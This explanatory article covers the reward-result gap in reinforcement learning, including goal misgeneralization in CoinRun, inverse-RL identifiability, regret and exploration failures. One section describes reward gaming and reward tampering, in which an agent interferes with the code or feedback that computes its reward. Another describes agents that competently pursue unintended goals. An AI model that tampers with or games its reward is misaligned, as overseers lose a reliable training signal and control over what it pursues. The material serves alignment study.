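# The Reward–Result Gap: Why a Policy Trained on a Correct Reward May Not Pursue It

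## What is the reward–result gap?

The reward–result gap is the difference between the reward used to train an AI system and the reward that the trained system's behaviour seems to optimize. The term comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind. They were concerned that even if people managed to put what they want into a reward without mistakes, a system trained on it might still do something else.

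Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving scores. At each step the agent gets an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given any history of observations and actions. Because the rule covers every history, it also determines how the agent will act in situations that never came up in training.

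Rewards add up over time to the return, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Training starts from a poor policy, lets it act, and adjusts its parameters so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. Much of the reward–result gap arises because this process may never reach an optimal policy.

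### Separating "what" from "how"

A game's score can serve as the reward, but tasks like answering emails or running a business have no built-in score. Leike and colleagues address this with reward modelling, which has two parts. In the first, a user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, for instance by picking the better of two segments, and a neural network called the reward model learns from many such judgments to score behaviour as the user would. In the second, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on those scores. Both parts run at the same time, so the user keeps judging new behaviour as the policy changes and can correct the reward model when the policy finds a loophole in it.

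Engineers now train chatbots in much this way. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, contrasts a learned reward model with a newer method in which a program computes the reward by running a unit test or checking an answer for an exact match. The gap can occur with either method. Leike and colleagues define it for a reward model, but their explanation starts with an agent that has a correct reward function, whatever its source.

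Reward modeling separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The case for this separation assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, which is true of many tasks but not all. Peer reviewers, for example, routinely assess research that they could not have done themselves. Where the assumption holds, a user can teach an agent to do things that the user cannot do. The reinforcement learning algorithm works out which of a thousand earlier actions caused a good outcome (the credit assignment problem), so the user does not have to. The user also does not have to comment on every interaction, which matters because an agent can need weeks of play to learn one Atari game. When a better learning algorithm appears, engineers can plug it in.

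Because the objective is in one network and the behaviour in another, researchers can also check separately whether the reward model agrees with the user and whether the policy does well by the reward model. Leike and colleagues describe this as splitting trust between the two. They expect the reward model to be easier to interpret and debug, and write that "If we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for." This is false when there is a reward–result gap, because the policy is then not pursuing the reward it was trained on.

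A short proof in the same paper shows that a correct reward is enough in principle, if the policy is optimal for it. Let *H* be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends, and suppose that *H* is not empty. Then there is a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to *H*. Any policy that is optimal for this reward function produces behaviour from *H* with probability 1.

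However, the proof applies only to optimal policies, and training may not produce one. Leike and colleagues add that a real reward model may lack the capacity to represent such a reward, may need more feedback than people can supply, or may generalize wrongly. They also ask whether the trained agent's behaviour will be close enough to *H*. The rest of the agenda gives little support for this last condition. The agenda's two stated assumptions are that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that evaluation is easier than production. Both concern the "what", and the agenda states no assumption that reinforcement learning will turn a good reward into a policy that serves it.

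### The definition and the causes

Leike and colleagues define the reward–result gap using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Let *r* be the reward model and π the policy trained on it. Suppose that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, applied to π, recovers a reward function *r′*, which they describe as the one the agent "seems to be optimizing". The reward–result gap appears as a difference between *r* and *r′*.

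The word "seems" limits the definition to which reward would account for the network's choices, and leaves open what happens inside the network. The word "perfect" makes the definition an idealization, since many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Leike and colleagues do not propose a way to measure how far *r* lies from *r′*, so one can say there is a gap without being able to state its size.

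Later usage is looser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) repeats the definition accurately, but then summarizes it as the difference between a system's observed behavior and what its programmers want it to do. The two versions agree when the reward is correct, but when the reward is faulty, the summary covers many cases that the definition excludes, because a policy can pursue a bad reward perfectly and still not do what its programmers want. The stricter definition is the useful one here.

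The reasons for the gap, Leike and colleagues write, are plentiful, and the ones they list are mostly familiar troubles of reinforcement learning:

- *Sparse rewards.* The reward pays out rarely, perhaps only when a long task is complete. An untrained policy never completes the task, every attempt scores zero, and the algorithm has nothing by which to tell a better attempt from a worse one. The trouble has not gone away. Verma devotes a chapter to language-model training runs that start at a reward of zero, and recommends partial credit when the reward stays pinned there.
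- *Poorly shaped rewards.* Shaping means adding smaller rewards for progress towards the goal. A reward can rank the best behaviour first and still give no usable hint on the way to it.
- *Rewards of the wrong order of magnitude.* The size of the numbers affects how strongly each attempt changes the policy, so a bad scale can make learning erratic or bring it almost to a halt.
- *Stalled training.* Engineers choose certain settings in advance, such as how large a step each update takes. With bad settings, improvement can stop long before the policy is any good.
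- *Too little exploration.* The agent settles on the best thing that it has tried and never tries the better thing.
- *Unintended behaviour during learning.* The agent already acts while its policy is half-formed.
- *Changed situations.* Something outside the agent alters the range of states that it meets, so that what it learned no longer fits.
- *Adversarial inputs.* Someone crafts an observation in order to make the policy go wrong.

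Exploration has the most theoretical support as a cause of the gap. Leike and colleagues cite proofs that even a Bayes-optimal agent, which acts in the best possible way given its beliefs about its environment, can fail to converge to the optimal policy. If its beliefs imply that testing an untried option would lose too much reward, the agent never tests it and never learns that it was good. So the gap can come from ideal reasoning with unlucky starting beliefs, as well as from careless engineering.

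The list mixes two situations. In most of the items, training fails to find a policy that scores well on the training reward. In the last two, training may have found an excellent policy, and trouble starts only when the inputs change. Leike and colleagues introduce the list by saying that the agent may fail to converge to an optimal policy, which describes the first situation much better than the second. The definition fits the second situation better. A policy that performs badly because its reward was too sparse differs from one that optimizes the reward, but there is hardly some other reward that it "seems to be optimizing". An agent that handles changed surroundings skilfully but heads for the wrong place fits those words exactly.

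### Its place among the five challenges

The reward–result gap is the last of five challenges that Leike and colleagues expect when reward modelling is applied to harder tasks. The others are the amount of feedback a reward model needs, the mismatch between the situations the feedback covers and those the agent meets, reward hacking, and outcomes so harmful that the agent must avoid them even once. Most of these concern whether the reward model is correct, whereas the gap is about how to train an agent to reliably do what a correct reward model rewards.

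The agenda offers ten approaches and a chart that matches them to challenges. Three carry the number of the reward–result gap, and each of these also serves other challenges:

| Approach | Also meant for | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes | Training on inputs built to cause failure |
| Uncertainty estimates | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution | Deferring to a person, or acting cautiously, on unfamiliar inputs |
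| Inductive bias | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution | Building in a preference for the right solutions among those that fit the data |

The explanation of how adversarial training, uncertainty estimates and inductive bias would close the gap is fairly thin. The discussion of adversarial training begins with inputs that fool neural networks, which suits a policy under attack, but then turns to agents that look for weaknesses in the reward model. Uncertainty estimates are presented as a desirable feature of the reward model, although handing over to a human would help a policy facing unfamiliar inputs. The discussion of inductive bias (the tendency of a model and its training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well) is explicitly about the reward model's bias and mentions the agent's only in passing.

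None of the three obviously helps with sparse rewards, stalled training or poor exploration. Leike and colleagues presumably expected general progress in reinforcement learning to address those problems, since one advantage of their design was that it let them swap in a more capable agent.

They also suggest, outside the chart, that engineers might tailor the reward model to the agent's particular shortcomings, depending on the kind of gap. For example, they could shape the reward to steer the agent away from unsafe states. Giving partial credit to a language model that never gets a full answer right is a similar approach. This can work, but the reward then mixes what the user wants with corrections for this agent's usual mistakes. A reader who inspects such a reward model must know the policy's habits to tell the two apart, which the division between "what" and "how" was supposed to make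 unnecessary.

### How the gap differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting an error in the reward or in the process that computes it. Leike and colleagues distinguish two forms. In reward gaming, the agent finds something undesirable that the reward function rewards highly. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, such as the code that runs the reward model or the feedback that trains it. In both forms, the policy gets high reward, but the reward is wrong.

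Engineers increasingly train robot policies on learned visual rewards, which are models that score how well the robot did from camera images and a task description. In the experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), optimizing a policy on such a reward produced what the paper calls wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the instructed action on a different object, such as another drawer, and the requested task fails. These failures became more common alongside real successes, since training turned low-scoring attempts into both. The usual checks did not reveal the problem, because the reward model still separated successes from failures overall and the policy's success rate still rose. In this case the policy follows its reward well enough, but the reward model scores actions on the wrong object too highly.

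The video game CoinRun illustrates the reward–result gap. An agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. This reward matched what they wanted the agent to do, so it contained no loophole. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. It behaved as if it were pursuing a different reward, one for reaching the right-hand end.

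The two problems have different remedies. Leike and colleagues hold that better reward models can in principle solve reward gaming, but they say that not knowing whether this works in practice is perhaps the biggest weakness of their approach. A better reward model would not help the CoinRun agent, because no better reward than the coin is available. Langosco and colleagues instead changed the training levels, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. In real systems the two problems can occur together, so that the reward is slightly wrong and the policy doesn't quite pursue it.

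### Ideal, design and revealed specification

A scheme from the same year separates the two failures. Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three levels at which one can describe what an AI system is for, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) restate in *Goal Misgeneralization* as three kinds of objective. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind (their "wishes"). The design objective is what they use to build the system (the "blueprint"), which in reinforcement learning is the reward. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system then does (the "behaviour").

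| Level | Robot in *CriticHack* | CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Act on the drawer that the instruction names | Reach the coin |
| Design | A visual score that also favours acting on another drawer | 10 points for reaching the coin |
| Revealed | Act on a drawer, sometimes the wrong one | Reach the right-hand end of the level |

The reward–result gap is a mismatch between the design specification and the revealed specification. The coin agent has this gap, whereas the robot's problem is a mismatch between the ideal and design specifications. According to Shah and colleagues, which goal fits a system's behaviour depends on the environment, so no single revealed objective exists. In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" describe the CoinRun agent equally well, and only its behaviour in the altered levels distinguishes them. A policy can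 therefore have a reward–result gap from the end of training that doesn't show until the environment changes.

The boundary of the design level is partly a matter of convention. Shah and colleagues identify the design level with the scoring function. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "specification" more broadly, to cover the training environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward. Under that usage, a set of game levels with the coin always in one place is itself a design mistake, as are badly chosen training settings, so several causes of the reward–result gap would count as misspecification. Someone who reads that a system's "specification was correct" needs to know which usage is meant, because a correct reward is much easier to guarantee than a correct reward, environment and algorithm together.

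*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test environments for a range of safety problems and sorted them into problems of specification and problems of robustness. Shifts in the environment and adversaries fell under robustness, and the 2018 agenda refers back to this work when it lists such changes among the causes of the gap. Robustness in this sense means withstanding disturbances, and that framing shaped what Leike and his co-authors expected a disturbance to do to a policy. They write that a change in the observations could make the policy's output "useless", and that in some cases further training can restore the policy as long as the reward model is still intact. The agent they describe breaks down, as one did when Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map.

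The CoinRun agent stays competent, and the 2018 agenda does not account for a policy like it. Leike and his co-authors list distribution shift among the causes, but they never suggest that a policy might learn an objective of its own in training and then pursue it competently in new surroundings. They come closest when discussing how much feedback a reward model needs, where they remark that agents without human inductive biases may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways.

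They cite a 2016 page from Arbital, an online encyclopedia, on "optimization daemons", which are optimizers that arise inside a system as a product of some other optimization. But they cite it for a different worry, that an agent might have an incentive to build other agents as helpers. A year after their paper, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a framework to replace the talk of daemons, and described a trained model that searches for ways to achieve the wrong objective as one kind of reward–result gap.

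## How could one tell which reward a policy is optimizing?

Leike and colleagues define the reward–result gap in terms of "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning. No perfect method exists, and better algorithms and more data would not produce one, because behaviour alone does not determine a single reward.

In a toy example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step, and a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. A coin somewhere in the corridor is worth 10 points, and there are no other rewards or penalties. The episode ends when the agent reaches the coin or after six steps, and there is no discounting. During training, the coin is always in cell 4.

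Suppose one policy always goes right, another goes to the coin wherever it is, and a third, a random walker, moves left or right with equal chance. Someone watching training episodes cannot tell the right-goer from the coin-seeker, because both take two steps right and collect 10 points.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start from behaviour that they assume to be optimal and look for the reward behind it. They find the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which is useless as an explanation because all policies do equally well under it, so it fits any behaviour.

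The Gradient's introduction *Learning from humans* describes how Ng and Russell choose among the rewards that fit a policy. They prefer a reward under which the best action beats the next best by a wide margin, and one that is small and non-zero in only a few states. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researchers, and the policy's behavior is not evidence for them. For the right-goer, they would plausibly pick out a single reward at the right-hand end of the corridor, but they could not settle whether it is a reward for reaching the cell or for getting the coin, because in training the coin is always in that cell.

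Ruling out the zero reward leaves plenty of others. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ to every state, rather like an altitude, then pays the agent for climbing and charges it for descending:

r₂(s, a, s′) = r₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action a, and s′ is the state after it. Over a whole run the differences between r₁ and r₂ cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent can't influence. So r₁ and r₂ rank all policies the same way, even though their values may be very different.

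Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* how much rewards with the same best policies can differ. A new reward that shares its best policies with a given one can give each state any value, as long as the best actions attain that value exactly and all other actions fall short of it, by any amount. An optimal policy thus shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are.

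An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than one that always acts optimally. Many methods assume a "noisily rational" agent, which picks more valuable actions more often, according to a fixed exponential formula. It errs often when little is at stake and rarely when much is, so its error rates show how much each choice matters. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer still cannot detect potential shaping, or reward moved between the chance outcomes of an action in a way that keeps the average the same. Economists who study people's choices over time had found much the same limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar with the result that rewards producing the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential. All of this holds only if the observer knows the form of the noise and how the environment works.

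The ambiguity is often harmless. Someone who wants a reward in order to train a good policy in the same environment can use any candidate that fits, because they all lead to equally good policies. The trouble comes when the environment changes, which is also when a reward–result gap tends to show. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the consequences of actions differ between the old environment and the new one, the inferred reward could take any value whatever. Suppose a trapdoor never opened in training. Then nothing in the agent's behaviour there bears on what it would "get" for falling through. (The proof needs rewards that depend on where a step ends, and it weakens for simpler kinds.)

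Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data from the same environment doesn't help. Both they and Skalse and colleagues found that data from several environments reduces this ambiguity. In the corridor, one episode with the coin in cell 0 separates the right-goer from the coin-seeker, which no number of training episodes could do.

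### Separating aims from ability

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the behavioural model. Most methods assume that the agent chooses optimally, or optimally with some noise, which is wrong for people because they make systematic errors. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. There is no particular reason to expect a half-trained neural network to fit the simple model either.

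*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers how to infer an agent's reward without assuming anything about its rationality. It splits the agent into a reward and a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner accounts for all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The observer must find a planner and a reward that together give the observed policy.

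Their first theorem has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that connects them, namely the planner that ignores its reward and always returns that policy. So behaviour rules out no reward at all, even if the observer knows the whole policy in advance. Here are some pairs that fit the right-goer equally well in training:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 10 for reaching the coin |
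| Plans perfectly | 10 for reaching cell 4 |
| Ignores the reward and goes right | Zero, or anything else |
| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step right, 0 for each step left |
| Takes the step with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step right, 0 for each step left |
| Plans perfectly, but to get as little as possible | −10 for reaching the coin |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the contrived pairs in the lower rows. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Given any pair that yields the policy, a short program can run that pair to get the policy and then construct a contrived pair from it, such as a planner that always returns the policy or a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. The contrived pairs are therefore always close to the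 simplest available. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite, an agent that wants the reverse and plans in reverse, takes only two minus signs.

A sensible account of a real person, by contrast, is long. It has to include, for instance, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann state this half of the argument as a conjecture and give qualitative reasons for it. The other half depends on the program being in a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined. They think that observation alone isn't enough, and that an observer also needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning prior beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. An intuitive sense of what is reasonable is roughly this kind of assumption. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they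 often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

### What experiments add

One reply is that people routinely distinguish incompetence from different aims. Someone who sees a chess beginner lose a queen doesn't conclude that the beginner wanted to lose it. Researchers have much more evidence about a trained AI system than an observer has about a person. They know which reward it was trained on, and they can copy it, test it in situations they choose, vary its instructions if it takes any, and train it further.

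Prompting a language model, or putting a game agent in a new level, reveals more of its policy. This doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which assumes an observer who already knows the whole policy. In practice, though, observers know only a small part of the policy, and seeing more of it can make a previously plausible explanation implausible. For example, if a language model fails a task but then succeeds when told plainly that a correct answer is wanted, inability becomes a poor explanation of the failure.

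Fine-tuning, or brief further training, gives evidence that the policy's responses alone don't. Two networks could respond identically to every input and still learn at different speeds because their internals differ. If a system that failed at a task does it well after a handful of examples, it probably had most of the skill already. This inference also assumes that brief training uncovers ability rather than creating it. That seems to me a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, though it becomes less plausible as the training gets longer.

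Comparing a system before and after training is another source of evidence. In *IR³* (2026), researchers try to reconstruct the reward behind a language model fine-tuned on human feedback, using the model as it was before that training as a baseline. They assume that training made each response more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward. It follows that

reward = log(probability after training ÷ probability before) + a constant for that prompt

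Nobody can compute this directly for long texts, so the researchers train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from among several baseline responses, and they use the scores it learns as the reward. They acknowledge that several rewards can still induce the same policy. Measuring a reward–result gap this way is also a problem because the formula assumes that the trained policy is fully optimized for its reward. If training stalled halfway, the reconstructed reward would fit the half-trained policy, and what the system had failed to learn would look like something it didn't value.

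*Learning from Failures* (2025) also reconstructs the incentives of language models. It starts from the fact that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour, includes failures in the inference, and claims that this provably improves identifiability. This narrows the set of candidate rewards, but inferring the reward still requires an assumption about how the policy relates to it.

An agent's beliefs also make it harder to tell which reward it is optimizing. Suppose the right-goer cannot see the coin, and the experimenter moves the coin to cell 0. The agent still goes right. It might be pursuing the right-hand end, or it might be pursuing the coin and "believe", from long experience, that coins are on the right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take after a shift when we are uncertain about its whole model of the world,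 including the reward. Some experimenters now address the same ambiguity by changing what a language model believes and checking whether its actions change accordingly.

### Regret

One can avoid inferring a reward at all by asking a narrower question: how well does the policy do by this particular reward? Regret measures this. It is the best achievable expected return minus the return that the policy gets:

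regret(π; r, D) = max over all policies π\* of V(π\*; r, D) − V(π; r, D)

V(π; r, D) is the expected return of policy π under the reward r when situations come from the distribution D. Zero regret means that no policy does better on r in those situations, so r is one of the rewards that could explain π. Positive regret means that some other policy does better, so r is not one of those rewards. This is about as close as one can get to a usable version of the 2018 definition.

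A regret figure is meaningful only if both r and D are specified. Every policy has zero regret under the zero reward, and the same policy can have no regret in one set of situations and a great deal in another. Computing regret also requires the best achievable return, which is easy to find in a toy corridor but unknown in most real tasks. Comparing with the best policy found so far understates regret, while comparing with a ceiling such as a perfect test score usually overstates it.

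In the corridor, the policies "go right" and "go to the coin" both earn 10 in training. A random walker reaches cell 4 within six steps with probability 29/64, so it earns about 4.53 on average. If the coin is instead equally likely to be in cell 0, 1, 3 or 4, "go to the coin" still earns 10, but "go right" finds the coin only in cells 3 and 4 and earns 5 on average. The random walker finds a coin in cell 1 or 3 with probability 45/64 and one in cell 0 or 4 with probability 29/64. Its overall chance of finding the coin is therefore 37/64, and it earns about 5.78 on average.

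In the last column below, the reward is instead 10 points for reaching cell 4. The coin still moves about and still ends the episode. When the coin is in cell 3, it blocks the way and no policy can earn anything, so the best possible average is 7.5.

| Policy | Return in training | Regret in training | Return, coin moved | Regret, coin moved | Regret for "reach cell 4", coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
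| Go right | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Go to the coin | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Random walk | 4.53 | 5.47 | 5.78 | 4.22 | 4.45 |

Training regret identifies only the random walker. High regret suggests weak optimization, because much better policies exist and training hasn't found one. Zero regret is not evidence that the policy pursues the coin.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy. A corridor with the coin in cell 4 is non-distinguishing for the proxy "reach cell 4", and the training set contains only copies of that corridor.

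Adding a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. If the coin were in cell 0 in one training episode out of a hundred, the right-goer would still average 9.9, a regret of only 0.1. Real training stops short of the optimum, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by letting training return any policy within a small margin of the best. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin, training may return a policy that later pursues the proxy perfectly. The proof shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely, because the model leaves out inductive bias.

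Moving the coin raises the right-goer's regret from 0 to 5, which reveals that it was not pursuing the coin. The random walker's regret is lower, at 4.22, and it earns more than it did in training because cells 1 and 3 are next to the start and it often reaches them by chance. The coin column alone is therefore misleading, since it ranks the aimless policy above the purposeful one.

The last column separates the two policies. The right-goer has zero regret under "reach cell 4", so it is still competent but pursuing a different goal, while the walker does badly under both rewards. This test requires someone to propose "reach cell 4" as a candidate, which is easy in a corridor and harder for a system that does thousands of different tasks. The candidate must also predict behaviour in situations other than those that suggested it, because every policy has zero regret under some reward constructed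 to fit it, such as one that gives 1 point for each action the policy takes.

The random walker also shows a problem with the inference that Leike and colleagues' definition requires. An observer who assumes the walker is rational sees it take both moves in every cell and concludes that both are equally good. The only rewards that fit are those under which its choices make no difference, such as zero everywhere. An observer who assumes it is noisily rational, with a known level of noise, reaches the same conclusion. Either observer could be mistaking incompetence for indifference, since the walker may be a policy that has barely begun training on the coin reward, and its moves wouldn't reveal that. The agents-and-devices test, which compares goal-directed explanations of behaviour with purely mechanical ones, at least allows the conclusion that the walker has no goal.

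Measuring regret after a change has two caveats. First, D has to include the situations that matter. Taking the worst case over a set of levels instead of the average removes the need to guess how common each level will be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within that margin of the best on any mixture of those levels. The right-goer's worst-case regret is 10, which occurs when the coin is in cell 0 or 1. The guarantee doesn't cover levels outside the set. Second, the reward has to be correct in the new situations too. Leike and colleagues expect distribution shift to hurt the reward model more than the policy. With a learned reward, a jump in measured regret might mean that the policy is behaving worse, or that the reward model is now scoring it wrongly.

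### Measuring competence by retraining

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short AI Alignment Forum post, suggested treating robustness as two quantities: how well a system's capabilities carry over to new situations, and how well its objective does. In the corridor, the right-goer would keep its capabilities but not pursue the original objective. Mikulik noted that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities separately, whereas the drop in performance on the original objective gives a single clear number.

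A commenter, William_S, proposed a way to measure how competent a system is in the new situations, whatever it is pursuing. The method uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the system's behaviour in those situations, then trains a fresh system on that reward until it does as well as the original. More training steps indicate a more competent original. The measure is appealing because it depends less on a person's judgement of what counts as skilful.

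The competence measure gives sensible answers for the two extreme cases in the corridor. The random walker's inferred reward is zero. An untrained system already matches the walker on that reward, so the walker scores zero for competence. The right-goer's inferred reward is something like "reach cell 4", which takes some learning.

In between, it inherits the problems of the inference it begins with. If a chess program plays well but blunders in endgames, the inferred reward would count those blunders as good moves. The fresh system would then have to learn the same blunders, and the steps this took would count towards the original's competence. If the inferred reward gives 1 point for each thing the original does, the number of steps measures how hard the original is to imitate, which isn't quite the same as how capable it is.

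The count also depends on how easily the fresh system can learn from the inferred reward. A simple behaviour whose reward arrives only at the end of a long task can take far more training than a complicated one that is rewarded at every step. In such cases, the count would reflect the difficulty of training as much as the system being measured.

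## How does weak optimization open the gap?

A weakly optimized policy, roughly like the random walker in the corridor, has high regret on the same levels it trained on. This happens mostly because of how training turns rewards into changes to the policy.

### How learning stalls

Many current training methods compare several attempts at the same task. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write out the calculation for a widely used method called GRPO. The policy makes a group of attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

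advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38, so the policy moves strongly towards the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. Sparse rewards stop learning in this way because most groups contain no success. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of a success in a group of eight, so more than 99% of groups leave it unchanged.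 If its chance of success is one in a billion, learning will in practice never start.

Extra rewards along the way can help, but badly chosen ones create a different trap. Suppose an agent receives 0.5 for each step spent beside a marker, and 10 for reaching a goal six steps further on, which ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, staying at the marker forever is worth 5, and walking straight to the goal is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, so the reward ranks the right behaviour first. But leaving the marker and turning back before reaching the goal yields less reward than staying, so training pushes the policy away from leaving. If each step were equally likely to go onwards or back, 1 attempt in 64 would go straight to the goal, and that fraction falls as the policy learns to stay.

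In the simplest algorithms, multiplying every reward by ten makes every update ten times as large, so training may overshoot good parameter settings, while dividing by ten slows learning. GRPO avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, but that doesn't help when every reward in the group is zero.

Exploration fails when the policy rarely departs from what it already does. A common rule is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action otherwise. If there are four actions and the agent chooses randomly one time in ten, it has a 1 in 40 chance at each step of taking any particular action with a lower estimated value. The chance of taking three particular actions of this kind in a row is 1 in 64,000, so the agent will seldom find a reward that requires them.

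Adding a constant to every reward can change how much an agent explores. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) simulated agents that look for food in boxes, and found that a reward of zero for every hungry step worked much worse than a slightly negative one, such as −0.005. The agent's value estimates start close to zero. A slightly negative reward soon makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores, whereas a reward of zero doesn't have this effect.

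### Why ideal reasoning can stop exploring

Better reasoning does not always cure poor exploration. Even a Bayes-optimal agent, which accounts for the value of what it would learn from an action, can end up with a poor policy.

Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and it is in a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, so staying is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5. The room has a door that the agent has never opened. The agent believes that the room behind the door gives 1 per step forever with probability 0.4, which would be worth 10, and otherwise gives nothing. It also believes that the door would lock behind it, so it couldn't return. Going through the door is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the agent stays. If the second room does give 1 per step, the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. It never finds out, because staying gives the expected 0.5 per step and no evidence about the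 second room.

The result depends on the lock. If the agent could come back after one unpaid step, opening the door would be worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.9 × 5) = 6.7

and it would open the door at once. It would then refuse only if it gave the good room a probability below 1 in 11. Patience also helps when the agent can come back: at a discount of 0.99 the threshold falls to about 1 in 100. With the lock, patience makes no difference, since the comparison is 0.4 a step on average against 0.5 at any discount.

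An agent can get stuck on a poor policy merely because it believes that deviating would end all future reward, even if that belief is false. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs starting beliefs of this kind for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. Under a "dogmatic prior", AIXI is nearly certain that any departure from some chosen policy will bring zero reward forever. It therefore follows that policy without ever exploring, unless its expected future reward falls below a small threshold. It can get stuck on any option, or in any loop, that gives some reward. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prediction task in which such an agent gets a third of the bits right, fewer than random guessing would.

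A dogmatic prior is an extreme choice, but sensible priors don't entirely avoid the problem. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, restates a theorem by Laurent Orseau that if an agent's beliefs cover all computable environments, there is always some environment in which a Bayes-optimal policy never reaches the best possible performance. At some point the agent concludes that the expected reward doesn't justify more exploration. The 2018 agenda cites Leike and Hutter's paper and Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) for its remark about Bayes-optimal agents.

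Leike and Hutter note that a Bayes-optimal agent does converge in a class of environments where it can always get back to any state, provided it looks further and further ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a way to add exploration. The agent draws one possible world at random, according to its beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. In the example, it would draw the good room with probability 0.4 and go through the door. But if its beliefs are accurate, 60% of the agents that go through end up locked in an empty room, and on average they do worse than the agents that stayed.

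The example also shows how a gap in the 2018 sense can appear in an agent that optimizes the correct reward. An observer who knows what is behind the door, and assumes the agent knows too, will see it choose 0.5 reward per step over 1 and infer a reward function that favors the first room.

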